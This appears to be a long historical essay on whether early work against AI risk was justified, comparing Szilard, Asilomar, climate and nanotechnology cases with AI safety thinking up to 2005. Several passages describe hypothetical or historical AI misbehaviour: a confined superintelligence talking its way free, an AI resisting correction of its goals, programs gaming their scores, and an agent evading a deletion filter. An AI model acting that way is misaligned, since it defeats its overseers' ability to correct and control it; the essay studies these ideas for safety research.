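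Szilard asked Fermi to keep quiet about the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how close Szilard came to succeeding. In February he warned Joliot-Curie's team in Paris that he might later cable to ask for secrecy. No cable had come by March, when the team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and his friends then proposed a more practical scheme. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Leading physicists in Britain and America agreed. Joliot-Curie refused, partly because a mistaken news report had convinced his team that an American group had already announced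 the main result. In April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, easily enough for a chain reaction. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that pointed the way to a plutonium bomb. He also wanted Fermi to keep secret his measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs, a property that makes it a good material for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague took Szilard's side and the figure went unpublished. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and turned to heavy water, but they never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

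The Germans might have overlooked Fermi's figure even if it had been published. According to Ord, Soviet physicists published an accurate account of carbon's properties in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the countries that could have used it seem not to have noticed. Fermi's name would have drawn more attention, though. Secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who guessed that America was working on a bomb when its best-known physicists stopped publishing.

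Katja Grace studied the whole episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and concluded that, on average across the ways events might have gone, Szilard probably slowed the German project (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). His efforts may have made little difference in practice, since the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

Szilard's most famous act, the letter to President Roosevelt that he prepared with Albert Einstein in 1939, seems to have mattered less than the secrecy campaign. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein told Grace that the bomb would probably have come at about the same time without the letter. The committee that Roosevelt set up did little, and a British report persuaded American officials to speed up in 1941. Wellerstein gives the secrecy campaign more weight because it created a system for reviewing papers that the government later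 took over.

Szilard was trying to stop Germany from getting the bomb first, not to prevent nuclear weapons, and he helped build the first reactor. He and several others also foresaw an arms race. They proposed international control of the bomb, but governments gave up on it as relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

### Asilomar, where the danger was immediate

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the result into living bacteria but stopped after another scientist objected. A year later, new methods made it easy to combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked researchers to pause some of these experiments voluntarily, and all of them did. In February 1975 scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California, agreed on safety rules and ended the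 pause. The main American funder of medical research made the rules a condition of its grants.

Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found no sign that anyone at Asilomar was preparing for dangers fifteen or more years away, which is what people working on AI risk were mostly doing. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that they spent little time on dangers even five years away, because they had enough to do with experiments that were already possible. She also found no one who had foreseen the technology many years in advance. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can respond quickly to an immediate danger, but not that they can prepare for one decades away.

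The danger turned out to be almost non-existent, so the rules were never really tested. Grace gives an example of how they might have failed. Suppose dangerous organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month, and the rules halve the chance of an escape. If the organisms cause stomach aches, the rules prevent half the harm. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, the rules delay the disaster by only about a month. Rules that make accidents rarer are therefore a poor defence when a single accident would be catastrophic.

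Asilomar had advantages that few other efforts share. The people calling for caution led a small field and could stop the experiments themselves. They wanted to avoid regulation by outsiders, and a law professor frightened them on the last night with a talk about their legal liability. They also kept the agenda narrow, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. Companies followed the rules voluntarily because they had strong incentives to comply and more money for safety than universities.

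Self-regulation also had weaknesses. Several participants noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while worrying about other people's. The Asilomar approach also suited the experiments of 1975 better than what came later. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* points out that it equated safety with physical containment, which doesn't help with crops designed to grow in open fields. Even so, the meeting improved laboratory safety in general, and organisers of later meetings on AI copied it.

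### Climate forecasts and solar power

In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney told the US National Academy of Sciences that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the Earth by about 3°C, with a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. The United Nations' climate panel gave the same central estimate in 2021. The foreword to the 1979 report warned that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting too long.

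Charney's panel had a well-understood mechanism and broad scientific support, which Soddy had lacked. Governments paid for more research, set up the UN climate panel in 1988 and signed a climate treaty in 1992. But yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have nearly doubled since 1979. Cutting emissions meant changing how most of the world produced its energy, which was much harder than getting a few dozen biologists to stop an experiment. The early forecast could not make governments act, but it was still useful because it gave them a sound basis for negotiation.

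Early research on solar power achieved more, though for a long time it looked like a failure. Bell Laboratories demonstrated a silicon solar cell in 1954 that turned about 6% of sunlight into electricity. The cells were so expensive that satellites were among their few good uses. After the oil crisis of 1973, the American and Japanese governments paid for research to make them cheaper, mainly to reduce their dependence on imported oil. In today's money, solar panels cost around $100 per watt of capacity in the mid-1970s and well under $1 by the late 2010s.

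By 1995 governments had spent two decades funding solar power, which still supplied a negligible share of the world's electricity. Much of the later fall in price came from mass production, which German subsidies encouraged after 2000 and Chinese manufacturers then greatly expanded. The early researchers deserve only part of the credit, but the manufacturers needed a working cell to improve. The researchers also had two advantages over anyone working on AI risk in 1995. They could measure their progress in efficiency and cost, and their work would have been valuable even if climate change had posed no danger.

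### Nanotechnology, a danger that has not arrived

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described machines that could build almost anything atom by atom. He warned that some of them would be able to copy themselves and, if they escaped, might consume the living world and turn it into "gray goo". That year he helped found the Foresight Institute to help people prepare. In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, repeated the warning in *Wired*. He thought the breakthrough needed to build such machines was likely within twenty years and wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research.

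The twenty years ended in 2020, and nobody has built such a machine. The warnings led to a modest effort. The Foresight Institute held meetings and wrote guidelines for developers against making self-copying machines that could survive in the wild, but so far there has been nothing to apply them to. Joy's article started a wide public argument, but the American government began a large nanotechnology programme at about the same time, mostly for new materials and electronics. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's machines were impossible. In 2004 Drexler himself wrote, with Chris Phoenix, that manufacturers would not need self-copying machines, so this kind of accident was easy to avoid.

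Szilard in 1934, like Drexler later, was describing something that might be possible, without a design that would work. Szilard's warning now looks visionary and Drexler's looks like a false alarm because fission was discovered less than five years later, while Drexler's machines have not appeared in forty. Someone in 1995 could not have told from the arguments alone whether AI would turn out more like Szilard's case or Drexler's. The people who worried about nanotechnology did not entirely waste their time, since some of them, including Drexler, later worked on AI risk.

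### How researchers chose the cases

MIRI chose Szilard as a case because people had cited him as someone who predicted a disruptive technology and successfully reduced the risk, and it gave much the same reason for choosing Asilomar. Grace's studies of the two cases made both successes look smaller. Because the cases were chosen as famous successes, the studies can't show how often early action works.

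For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), researchers looked for other cases by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty for good leads. One of them spent about half an hour on each of 20 cases, scoring it from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, such as how novel the threat was and how little feedback people had while they worked on a solution. Lack of feedback and how many years ahead people acted together carried about two thirds of the weight. No case scored higher than Szilard's 7.24. The researchers found no clear example of people solving a severe and complex problem decades ahead without feedback or wide scientific concern, though they judged six cases worth further study.

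These scores measure how closely a case resembles work on AI risk, not whether anyone succeeded. *The Population Bomb*, Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book predicting mass famine, scored 5.99, above Asilomar's 5.70. The highest-scoring new case, at 7.11, was Alexander Fleming's warning in 1945 that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria. AI Impacts spent half an hour on each case, which is too little to catch mistakes such as its claim that Fleming's warning came more than twenty years before the first documented resistance. Hospitals were finding resistant bacteria by the late 1940s.

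A longer search would still miss the cases that people have forgotten. Suppose 10 early efforts succeeded and 100 were false alarms or failures. If people remember half of the successes but only one in twenty of the others, a researcher will find five of each and conclude that early action works half the time, when it actually worked 9% of the time. Researchers can also underestimate how often early action works. When someone removes a danger early and quietly, there is no disaster to write about, and later observers may decide that the danger was never real. Many people now think this about the year 2000 computer bug, which programmers spent years fixing.

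AI Impacts did notice that almost everyone had more feedback than they expected, a pattern that may be less sensitive to these gaps. Emergency planners in New Orleans could learn from earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss army could watch other countries' wars before it had to fight one. The survey leaves open whether AI will provide feedback too, or is an exception because the first serious failure could be the last.

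### What the successes had in common

| Early action | Time before the danger | Mechanism known? | Who had to cooperate? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soddy's warnings, 1915–17 | About 30 years | No | Society at large | No visible effect |
| Szilard's first secrecy plan, 1935 | 10 years | No | Physicists in a few countries | Rejected |
| Szilard's later secrecy campaign, 1939–40 | 5 to 6 years | Yes | The same physicists | Failed in 1939, partly worked in 1940 |
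| Asilomar, 1974–75 | None | Mostly | One small field | Full compliance, little danger |
| Charney report, 1979 | Decades | Yes | Most of the world | Good forecast, emissions kept rising |
| Solar research, from 1954 | Decades | Not needed | Funders and engineers | Cheap power after about 60 years |
| Nanotechnology warnings, from 1986 | Unknown | No | Future developers | No danger yet |

Restraint worked best when people could name the dangerous experiment or result and when few people had to agree, although with so few cases this pattern could be an accident. Szilard proposed much the same secrecy in 1935 and 1939, but physicists took it seriously only after the discovery of fission. A single refusal in Paris defeated the 1939 plan, and acting on the findings of Charney's panel required cooperation from almost everyone.

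Solar research did not depend on either condition, because people wanted what it produced anyway. The better laboratory habits that came out of Asilomar were useful for the same reason. Someone choosing a project in 1995 could therefore have preferred work that would be valuable even if AGI never came, although other people were also most likely to do that work anyway.

Of these cases, Szilard's years of thinking are the best argument for starting work on a danger before its mechanism is known. His designs were wrong and his patent was useless, but within weeks of hearing about fission he was asking other physicists for secrecy. That benefit came from one man's unpaid obsession, so it supports having a few people think about a danger early but is little evidence about whether a thousand would have done better.

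## 1995: scattered warnings and little research

By 1995, scientists had been publishing warnings about AI for more than forty years, some of them where computer scientists would naturally see them. An AI researcher who began thinking about the danger that year, as Szilard began thinking about chain reactions in 1933, could have built on those warnings.

### Warnings from Turing to Vinge

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave his warning on BBC radio. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he described machines that learn from experience. He thought they would soon overtake people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he said, people should "expect the machines to take control". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another warning from that year, in which Turing considered keeping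 machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought humanity would still feel greatly humbled. He did not explain why machines would take control or what they would do with it, and he suggested no research.

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control systems, came closer to the modern problem. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the belief that a machine could never go beyond what its makers put into it. He pointed to checkers programs that learned from past games and could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Such a program adjusts the weight it gives to each feature of a position, so the programmer no longer knows why it makes a particular move. If a machine also acts faster than people can follow, they may not realize they should switch it off until it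 is too late.

Wiener also explained how a machine could do harm without malice. A bottle factory set to maximise production could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. A machine that learns strategy from war games could win on points while destroying the country it was meant to defend. He wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". His warning is close to what researchers now call the alignment problem, and it appeared in *Science*, one of the most widely read scientific journals. But Wiener did not say how to specify a purpose correctly or how to check that a machine had the right one. He compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who must often have run the lives of their Roman masters. He took the comparison no further, and he expected the human brain to stay ahead at some level for a long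 time.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave a reason why machines might overtake people suddenly. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could then design a still better one, in a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

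The difficulty lies in that condition, because people would need to trust the machine already before relying on it to tell them how to control it. Good offered no way to make a machine docile, and spent most of the paper on how brains store memories and meanings. He opened it by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Yet he also wrote that the machine's value, though enormous, could be positive or negative, because it might make humanity redundant.

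Good returned to the danger several times. His *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) proposed an association to deal with it, which still did not exist in 1995. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) quotes Good's hope that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, and his explanation of why cutting the power might not work. The machine could recommend its own operators, choose older ones who would not mind losing their jobs, and then replace them with robots.

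Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the most recent of the well-known warnings at a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He listed human extinction among the possible results and thought worse ones were conceivable.

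Vinge considered two defences and rejected both. The first was to confine the machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by people who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. The second was to build rules into the machine. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able, so competitors would build the more dangerous kind. Dai made a similar point about the trade-off between safety and ability 24 years later.

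Vinge also believed that no government could stop the process, though he hoped that people could influence how it began. He suggested connecting humans and computers more closely, but admitted that this might not be any safer. Someone who accepted the whole essay would have been justified in worrying, but would have had very little reason to start work on reducing the risk.

Together, the four writers had made much of the modern argument: machines could improve quickly, a badly chosen purpose could do great harm, and control might fail. Insiders had raised the question too. *The Mind of the Machine* quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as calling it unreasonable to think that machines would become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. He left open whether people could keep control of them.

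In 1995, nobody had the job of developing the argument. Futurists had discussed it since 1991 on the Extropians mailing list, but the subscribers kept their early messages private. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) describes thinking before 2000 as mostly speculation, without a formal framework or observations to support it. That is fair, but a framework was unlikely without people working on one.

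### The AI of the time

The AI systems researchers were building in 1995 did not look dangerous. The commercial success of the 1980s had been the expert system, a program that applies rules gathered from human specialists. One of the first, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

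Then the boom ended. Rules were expensive to write and maintain, and the programs failed on cases their programmers had not foreseen. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in the late 1980s. Japan's ten-year project to build intelligent computers ended in 1992 without producing them.

Researchers were also changing their minds about basic methods. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) recalled that when he was a student at Stanford in the 1980s, the expert-systems group treated probability as largely irrelevant. A 1988 book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl helped convince him that the group was wrong.

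Neural networks are programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. In 1995 they were small and had a mixed reputation. Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories had trained one to read handwritten digits in 1989. It had about 10,000 adjustable numbers, while today's large language models have many billions. By 1995 another network, TD-Gammon, had learned backgammon by playing against itself and played almost as well as the best humans.

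In 1965, I. J. Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain a vast artificial neural network and learn from positive and negative reinforcement. That describes today's AI fairly well, but nothing in 1995 showed that his guess was more likely to be right than others.

### What the failed forecasts justified

Many researchers ignored AGI for the simpler reason that earlier predictions had embarrassed the field. Muehlhauser (2016) studied those predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of work on AI risk, and found that enthusiasm peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, another of AI's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved within a generation.

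Some of the most notorious predictions are weaker evidence of bad forecasting than they seem. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. He denied saying it, and the article was full of mistakes. For example, it claimed that a robot was fit to explore the moon when the robot could barely travel down a straight corridor.

Not everyone shared the optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. By 1995, only the forecasts of 20 years or less had been proved wrong.

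| Forecast | Period it gave | Position in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 (chess champion only) | By 1967 | Wrong |
| Good, 1962 | 1978 | Wrong |
| Good, 1970 | 1984 to 2004 | About half over |
| 27% of the 1972 survey | By 1992 | Wrong |
| 32% of the 1972 survey | 1992 to 2022 | Open |
| 42% of the 1972 survey | After 2022 | Open |
| John McCarthy, AI researcher, 1977 | 1982 to 2477 | Open |
| Most participants in a 1992 workshop (hardware as powerful as a brain) | 2002 to 2032 | Open |
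| Vinge, 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Open |

The early failures made researchers cautious. According to Muehlhauser, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs, and in 1984 senior researchers held a panel to warn of an "AI winter" if expectations rose too high. The collection of forecasts he examined has only three forecasts of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on trends in computing power. He knew of no expert survey between 1972 and 2005, so the most recent survey available in 1995 was 23 years old.

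This record gave researchers good reason to distrust confident predictions of an early date for AGI, but much less reason to be sure that AGI was far off, since a field that had overestimated its progress could also underestimate it.

As a rough calculation, suppose that in 1956, when a meeting launched AI as a field, someone gave AGI a 1 in 300 chance of arriving in the first year. They then lowered that chance slightly after each year without AGI, using a standard rule for learning from repeated failures. By 1995, after 39 such years, the chance of AGI in the next thirty years would be 30/(299 + 39 + 30), or about 8%. It would be below 5% only if the starting chance were less than about 1 in 530.

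The 1 in 300 figure is invented, and the rule is based on the assumption that AGI could arrive in any year. Hanson's view that AI advances in many small steps would justify a much lower figure, but only for someone who knew how many steps were left, which the failed forecasts don't show.

Good sceptics did look at the methods. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that tasks such as recognising patterns might need a new kind of computer, in which no single component has a simple job of its own. Muehlhauser thinks that with more than 40 hours of study he would probably have shared Shannon's doubts about rapid progress. But Shannon's argument was about the computers of 1961. By 1995 researchers had small neural networks that spread a task over many components, so anyone relying on his argument needed to check whether it still applied.

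### A planner that would refuse to delete files

Weld and Etzioni (1994), two computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to turn the worry into a technical problem in *The First Law of Robotics*, which they subtitled "a call to arms". The title comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Weld and Etzioni argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers found a credible way to make them safe. They were concerned with everyday damage rather than extinction.

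Two of their examples are agents that nobody would want, even though they do what they are told. One is a robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. The other is a software agent that is told to get disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that have no backup.

Weld and Etzioni decided against giving the agent a numerical value for every possible state of the world, because the agent might then have to examine every plan to find the best one. They wanted a method that needed less computation and would fit into the planning programs of the time. Those programs worked backwards, first finding an action that would achieve the goal and then finding other actions that would make the first one possible.

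Their main safety rule is called `dont-disturb`. It takes a condition C, written in logic, and forbids the agent to make C false where it was true at the start. Let W₀ be the initial state of the world and Wⱼ the state after the agent's j-th action. A plan obeys `dont-disturb(C)` if, at every step j and for every object that C could apply to,

if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ.

The agent is responsible only for new violations. If the rule is to keep a colleague's files private and one of them is already public, the agent does not have to hide it, but it may not expose another. An agent that does nothing therefore obeys every rule, so no set of these rules can be contradictory. The rules also take priority over commands. If every way of carrying out a command would break a rule, the agent should refuse it.

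Before adding an action to its plan, the planner compares each effect of the action with each rule and works out when the effect would break the rule. If it could, the planner has four possible repairs:

1. Disavow: if the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage and the planner can add it.
2. Confront: some effects happen only under a certain condition. A copy command, for instance, might destroy an older file only if that file has the same name as the new copy. The planner can add the command as long as it also makes sure that the condition is false when the command runs.
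3. Evade: the planner can keep the action if it arranges for the rule to hold afterwards in some other way.
4. Refuse: otherwise, the planner leaves the action out and looks for another route to the goal.

For the disk, the user gives the agent this rule, in which "∨" means "or":

`dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))`

The rule requires that every file f either still exist or have a copy on tape. One action open to the planner is deleting a document called paper.tex, which would break the rule if paper.tex is not on tape.

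The planner can't disavow the effect, because the file existed at the start, and it can't confront the effect, because the delete command always removes the file. It can evade the problem by copying paper.tex to tape before deleting it, or it can refuse to delete the file and free space some other way. If there is no tape drive and nothing else to delete, it should tell the user that it will not carry out the order.

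A second rule, `restore`, covers changes that matter only if the agent doesn't undo them. For example, an agent might uncompress old mail files to search them, which is harmless if it compresses them again. A plan obeys `restore(C)` if anything described by C that was true at the start is true again at the end, unless the user's goal requires otherwise. The planner puts safety first, then the user's goal, then cleanup, so it finds a safe plan for the goal before adding whatever cleanup steps it can.

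Weld and Etzioni also saw problems that neither rule solved. An agent has to use up some resources, and it is hard to say how much is too much. Asimov's rule also requires a robot to prevent harm by others. Weld and Etzioni guessed that users would find such an agent extremely annoying, and noted that it might neglect its work to search for dangers.

### Why the method did not carry over

Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows the starting state completely and correctly, that nothing but the agent changes the world, and that every action has fully predictable effects. A programmer must also list every change each action makes, and somebody must write down each kind of harm in the same logical terms.

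These assumptions can fail even on an ordinary computer. The tape may be damaged. Another user may edit paper.tex after the agent has copied it. A list of effects may omit that moving one file can overwrite another, and the agent won't protect anything that people forgot to cover with a rule.

The problem is more basic for a neural network that has learned to operate a computer, because nobody has written a list of its actions and their effects to check against the rule. The network may contain something equivalent to "this file has no backup", but its designers can't identify a symbol with that meaning. It may also have learned to delete files habitually, without a planning step at which the rule could block the deletion.

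Engineers can still put a check outside the network, such as a filter that blocks the deletion of any file that has no copy. This helps, but only with actions that somebody thought to block. If the filter covers only deletion, a capable system could free the same space by replacing the file with an empty one.

The problem has remained relevant longer than the solution, and researchers now study it in learned systems under the name of avoiding side effects. But the call to arms did not create a research field, and Etzioni later became a public sceptic about the danger from superintelligence.

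### A question at the end of a textbook

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published in 1995, became the standard textbook in the field. Russell reproduced its closing passage in a later talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*. The passage begins with a David Lodge novel in which a character confuses a panel of literary theorists by asking each one, "What if you were right?" Russell and Norvig suggest that asking AI researchers "What if you succeed?" can have the same effect. They then cite an idea from Moravec and the computer scientist Edward Fredkin that humanity might care less about its own survival once it had created beings of higher intelligence. The passage ends, "Something to think about, anyway."

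This put the question in front of a generation of students, but gave them no problem to work on. In the 2017 interview, Russell explained why he could not have gone much further. He said that by 1994 he could see that success might bring mass unemployment, and that building something smarter than yourself raises an obvious issue of control, but he did not understand well exactly why people would fail to keep control. He knew the comparison with gorillas, who have done badly since humans appeared. But gorillas did not design humans, and people would be designing AI, so it was reasonable to ask why they would not simply design it to obey.

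Russell answered this in a later talk. A system optimising for a goal that leaves out some of what people value often pushes the missing things to extremes. Wiener's bottle factory, a simple case, had been in print for 34 years by 1994. AI programs had already behaved this way. Doug Lenat, Russell's first adviser at Stanford, had reported that a rule in his learning program Eurisko earned a high score by taking credit for other rules' discoveries. In 1994 the computer scientist Karl Sims published work on simulated creatures that evolved to move quickly. He had to prevent them from gaining speed just by falling over.

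So Russell was missing an explanation that one thoughtful person could have assembled from published work without much money. But until someone did, a large research programme would have had no agreed problem to solve.

### What a researcher could have done

All four kinds of work were possible in principle, though for some there was hardly anything useful to do.

| Work open in 1995 | Would it have survived the change to deep learning? |
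|---|---|
| Direct research on rules for logical planners | The problem would, the methods mostly not |
| Direct research on why a literal-minded goal goes wrong | Yes |
| Direct research on small learning programs that cheat their score | Largely |
| Field-building through teaching, workshops and surveys | Yes, if the people stayed |
| Early preparation of rules for AI developers, or of the public | Probably little |
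| Steering AI toward safer designs | Only if it did not depend on one technique |

Conceptual work was the safest direct research because it didn't require predicting how AI would work. Someone could have combined Wiener's point about purposes with Good's point about improvement and asked what a capable machine would do to anyone who tried to correct it. Researchers could also have run small experiments with learning programs, although choosing those over planners in 1995 would have been partly a guess.

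Building the field would have taken little effort because so little existed. Russell and Norvig could have written a chapter instead of a few paragraphs. Someone could have repeated the 1972 survey, or organised the discussions that Good had asked for in 1970. A professor who assigned one student a year a thesis on safety would have trained ten people by 2005, and they could have moved to neural networks when the field did.

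Rules for AI developers would have been premature, because no company was building anything that the rules could have covered. Warning the public would have been difficult, because researchers could not say that AI might destroy humanity without also saying that AI research might succeed, and that kind of claim had already embarrassed the field twice.

Steering AI research faced the same obstacle as Soddy's warnings, because nobody knew which designs to avoid. Pearl's influence shows that one good book could change how AI researchers thought, but a book on safety in 1995 could only have raised a better question, without a better method like the one Pearl offered.

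### One person, fifty or a programme

The best argument for a national programme, or at least for fifty researchers, is that an 8% chance of AGI within thirty years would be high for something that might cause extinction, even if catastrophe were far from certain to follow. If making AI safe requires a long series of discoveries, thirty years is not much time. Fifty researchers at perhaps $100,000 each would have cost $5 million a year, when industry had recently been spending billions on expert systems. If they stayed and the group grew by 10% a year, it would have had about 870 members by 2025.

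However, the fifty would have had to come from the AI field of 1995, and most would have studied the systems they knew. They might have spent fifteen years improving safety rules for logical planners that deep learning then replaced. Progress toward AGI would have looked slow for most of that time, giving funders good reason to cancel the programme and its members good reason to leave. If 5% had left each year, the total would have been under 190 instead of 870. A prominent failure might also have made safety research less respectable when neural networks began to succeed.

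One could argue against funding even one person. Any professor with a free summer could have worked out the explanation Russell lacked, and work on speech recognition or medical software was far more certain to be useful. But almost nobody spent a summer on it, and one volunteer can lose interest or be wrong without anyone noticing.

The evidence of 1995 therefore justified about five to ten people, some of them part-time, in contact with one another and free to change methods. Hanson accepts a number in that range for a distant risk. The work would have cost less than $1 million a year, and the first tasks were clear enough: explain why control of AI might fail, test the explanation on small learning programs, and ask AI researchers what they expected. With fifty people, there would have been a serious risk of not finding or keeping enough good ones, and a national programme would have been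 a mistake.

An individual researcher could reasonably carry on with ordinary AI work in 1995. The field as a whole is harder to defend, because it had thousands of members and could have spared ten to study existential risk. Within a few years, people with no university posts in AI had taken up the subject instead.

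## 2005: a few people outside mainstream AI research

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 20 and self-taught when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. The founders wanted to build an AI more intelligent than people, and to do it soon. The institute, now called MIRI, turned to safety later and became the centre of early work on AI risk.

### An institute that meant to build AI

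When the institute became a charity in April 2001, Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity". By this he meant designing and teaching a "seed AI", a program that could understand and improve itself until it surpassed humans. That summer the institute started developing a programming language for this, but cancelled the project in 2003.

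According to MIRI (2024), the founders were in a hurry because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky dropped this assumption while studying how to make an AI benevolent, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003.

The date is uncertain. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky places the change in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and decided that they would have been lethal if anyone had made them work. He had noticed the problem by 2001, but had not really believed that failure was possible. Yet in *My Naturalistic Awakening* he admits that he is unsure of the order of these events, or even the year. Burden could not date the institute's change of aim either.

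The change was also smaller than a move from building AI to preventing harm from it. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the purpose on the institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute was concerned about safety and planned to build AI from the start. Around 2002, Yudkowsky gave up only the idea of going ahead before he knew how to make it safe.

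The institute had very little money for either purpose. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's review of its tax filings, shows that it held about $32,000 at the end of 2004 and spent about $72,000 on its programmes in 2005. Yudkowsky, its main researcher, lived on research grants from the institute. It appointed an executive director in March 2004 and moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. That December the investor Peter Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 in donations, more than the programmes had cost all year. The institute still had only four full-time employees when GiveWell (2011) interviewed its staff.

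Nobody counted the world's AI researchers in 2005, but if there were 5,000, each costing $100,000 a year, the institute spent about one dollar on its programmes for every $7,000 spent on AI researchers. In October 2005 DARPA, the American military's research agency, paid a $2 million prize to the team whose driverless car won a race across the Mojave Desert, which would have covered the institute's programmes for 27 years.

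### An AI that expects to be wrong

The institute's main early publication, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), was nearly as long as a book. It called an AI "Friendly" if it benefits people without harming them and continues to do so however intelligent it becomes. Yudkowsky planned for a hard case, in which the AI improves itself within weeks or hours, nobody can restrain it, and the first version must contain no mistake that people cannot repair. Planning for such a case is like designing a bridge to hold far heavier traffic than expected. But Yudkowsky also thought this scenario was the most likely one, and that is the claim Hanson disputes.

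He assumed that the programmers would make mistakes, including mistakes about what the AI should value, so a list of good behaviour was not enough. The AI also had to let people correct it, and he explained why an AI with an ordinary design would not allow this.

Suppose an AI has three goals and its programmers want to delete the third. If the AI lets them, its later self will pursue only two of its present goals instead of all three. Stopping them is therefore better, judged by the goals it has now. The AI can reach this conclusion without fearing death or wanting power. This argument provided much of the explanation that Russell had lacked in 1994.

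An obvious remedy, giving the AI a higher goal such as satisfying its programmers, can also fail. Yudkowsky imagined an AI with this goal that offers to rewire its programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction. When the programmer objects, the AI replies that the rewiring will make him completely satisfied with the plan.

Yudkowsky proposed instead that the AI treat its goals as guesses about what is really Friendly. An objection from a programmer is then evidence that a guess is wrong, and an AI that wants to get the answer right has a reason to listen. He illustrated this with an AI that is 90% sure some action is Friendly. Out of 100,000 imaginary cases, the action is Friendly in 90,000, and the programmers respond as follows:

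| Programmers' response | Cases where the action is Friendly | Cases where it is not | Chance that it is Friendly, given the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| They approve | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| They say nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |
| They object | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |

One objection is enough to reverse the AI's opinion. The middle row is less comforting, because the AI becomes more confident when the programmers say nothing. That added confidence is reasonable only if they noticed the action and understood it, which becomes less likely as the AI grows more capable than they are.

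Yudkowsky also acknowledged that it is circular for the AI to trust its programmers' judgement because they have told it to, but he didn't think this was fatal. He warned that a careless version would fail in the same way as the satisfied programmer. If a typed message raises the AI's score for a goal, the AI may come to value the message itself and arrange to receive it.

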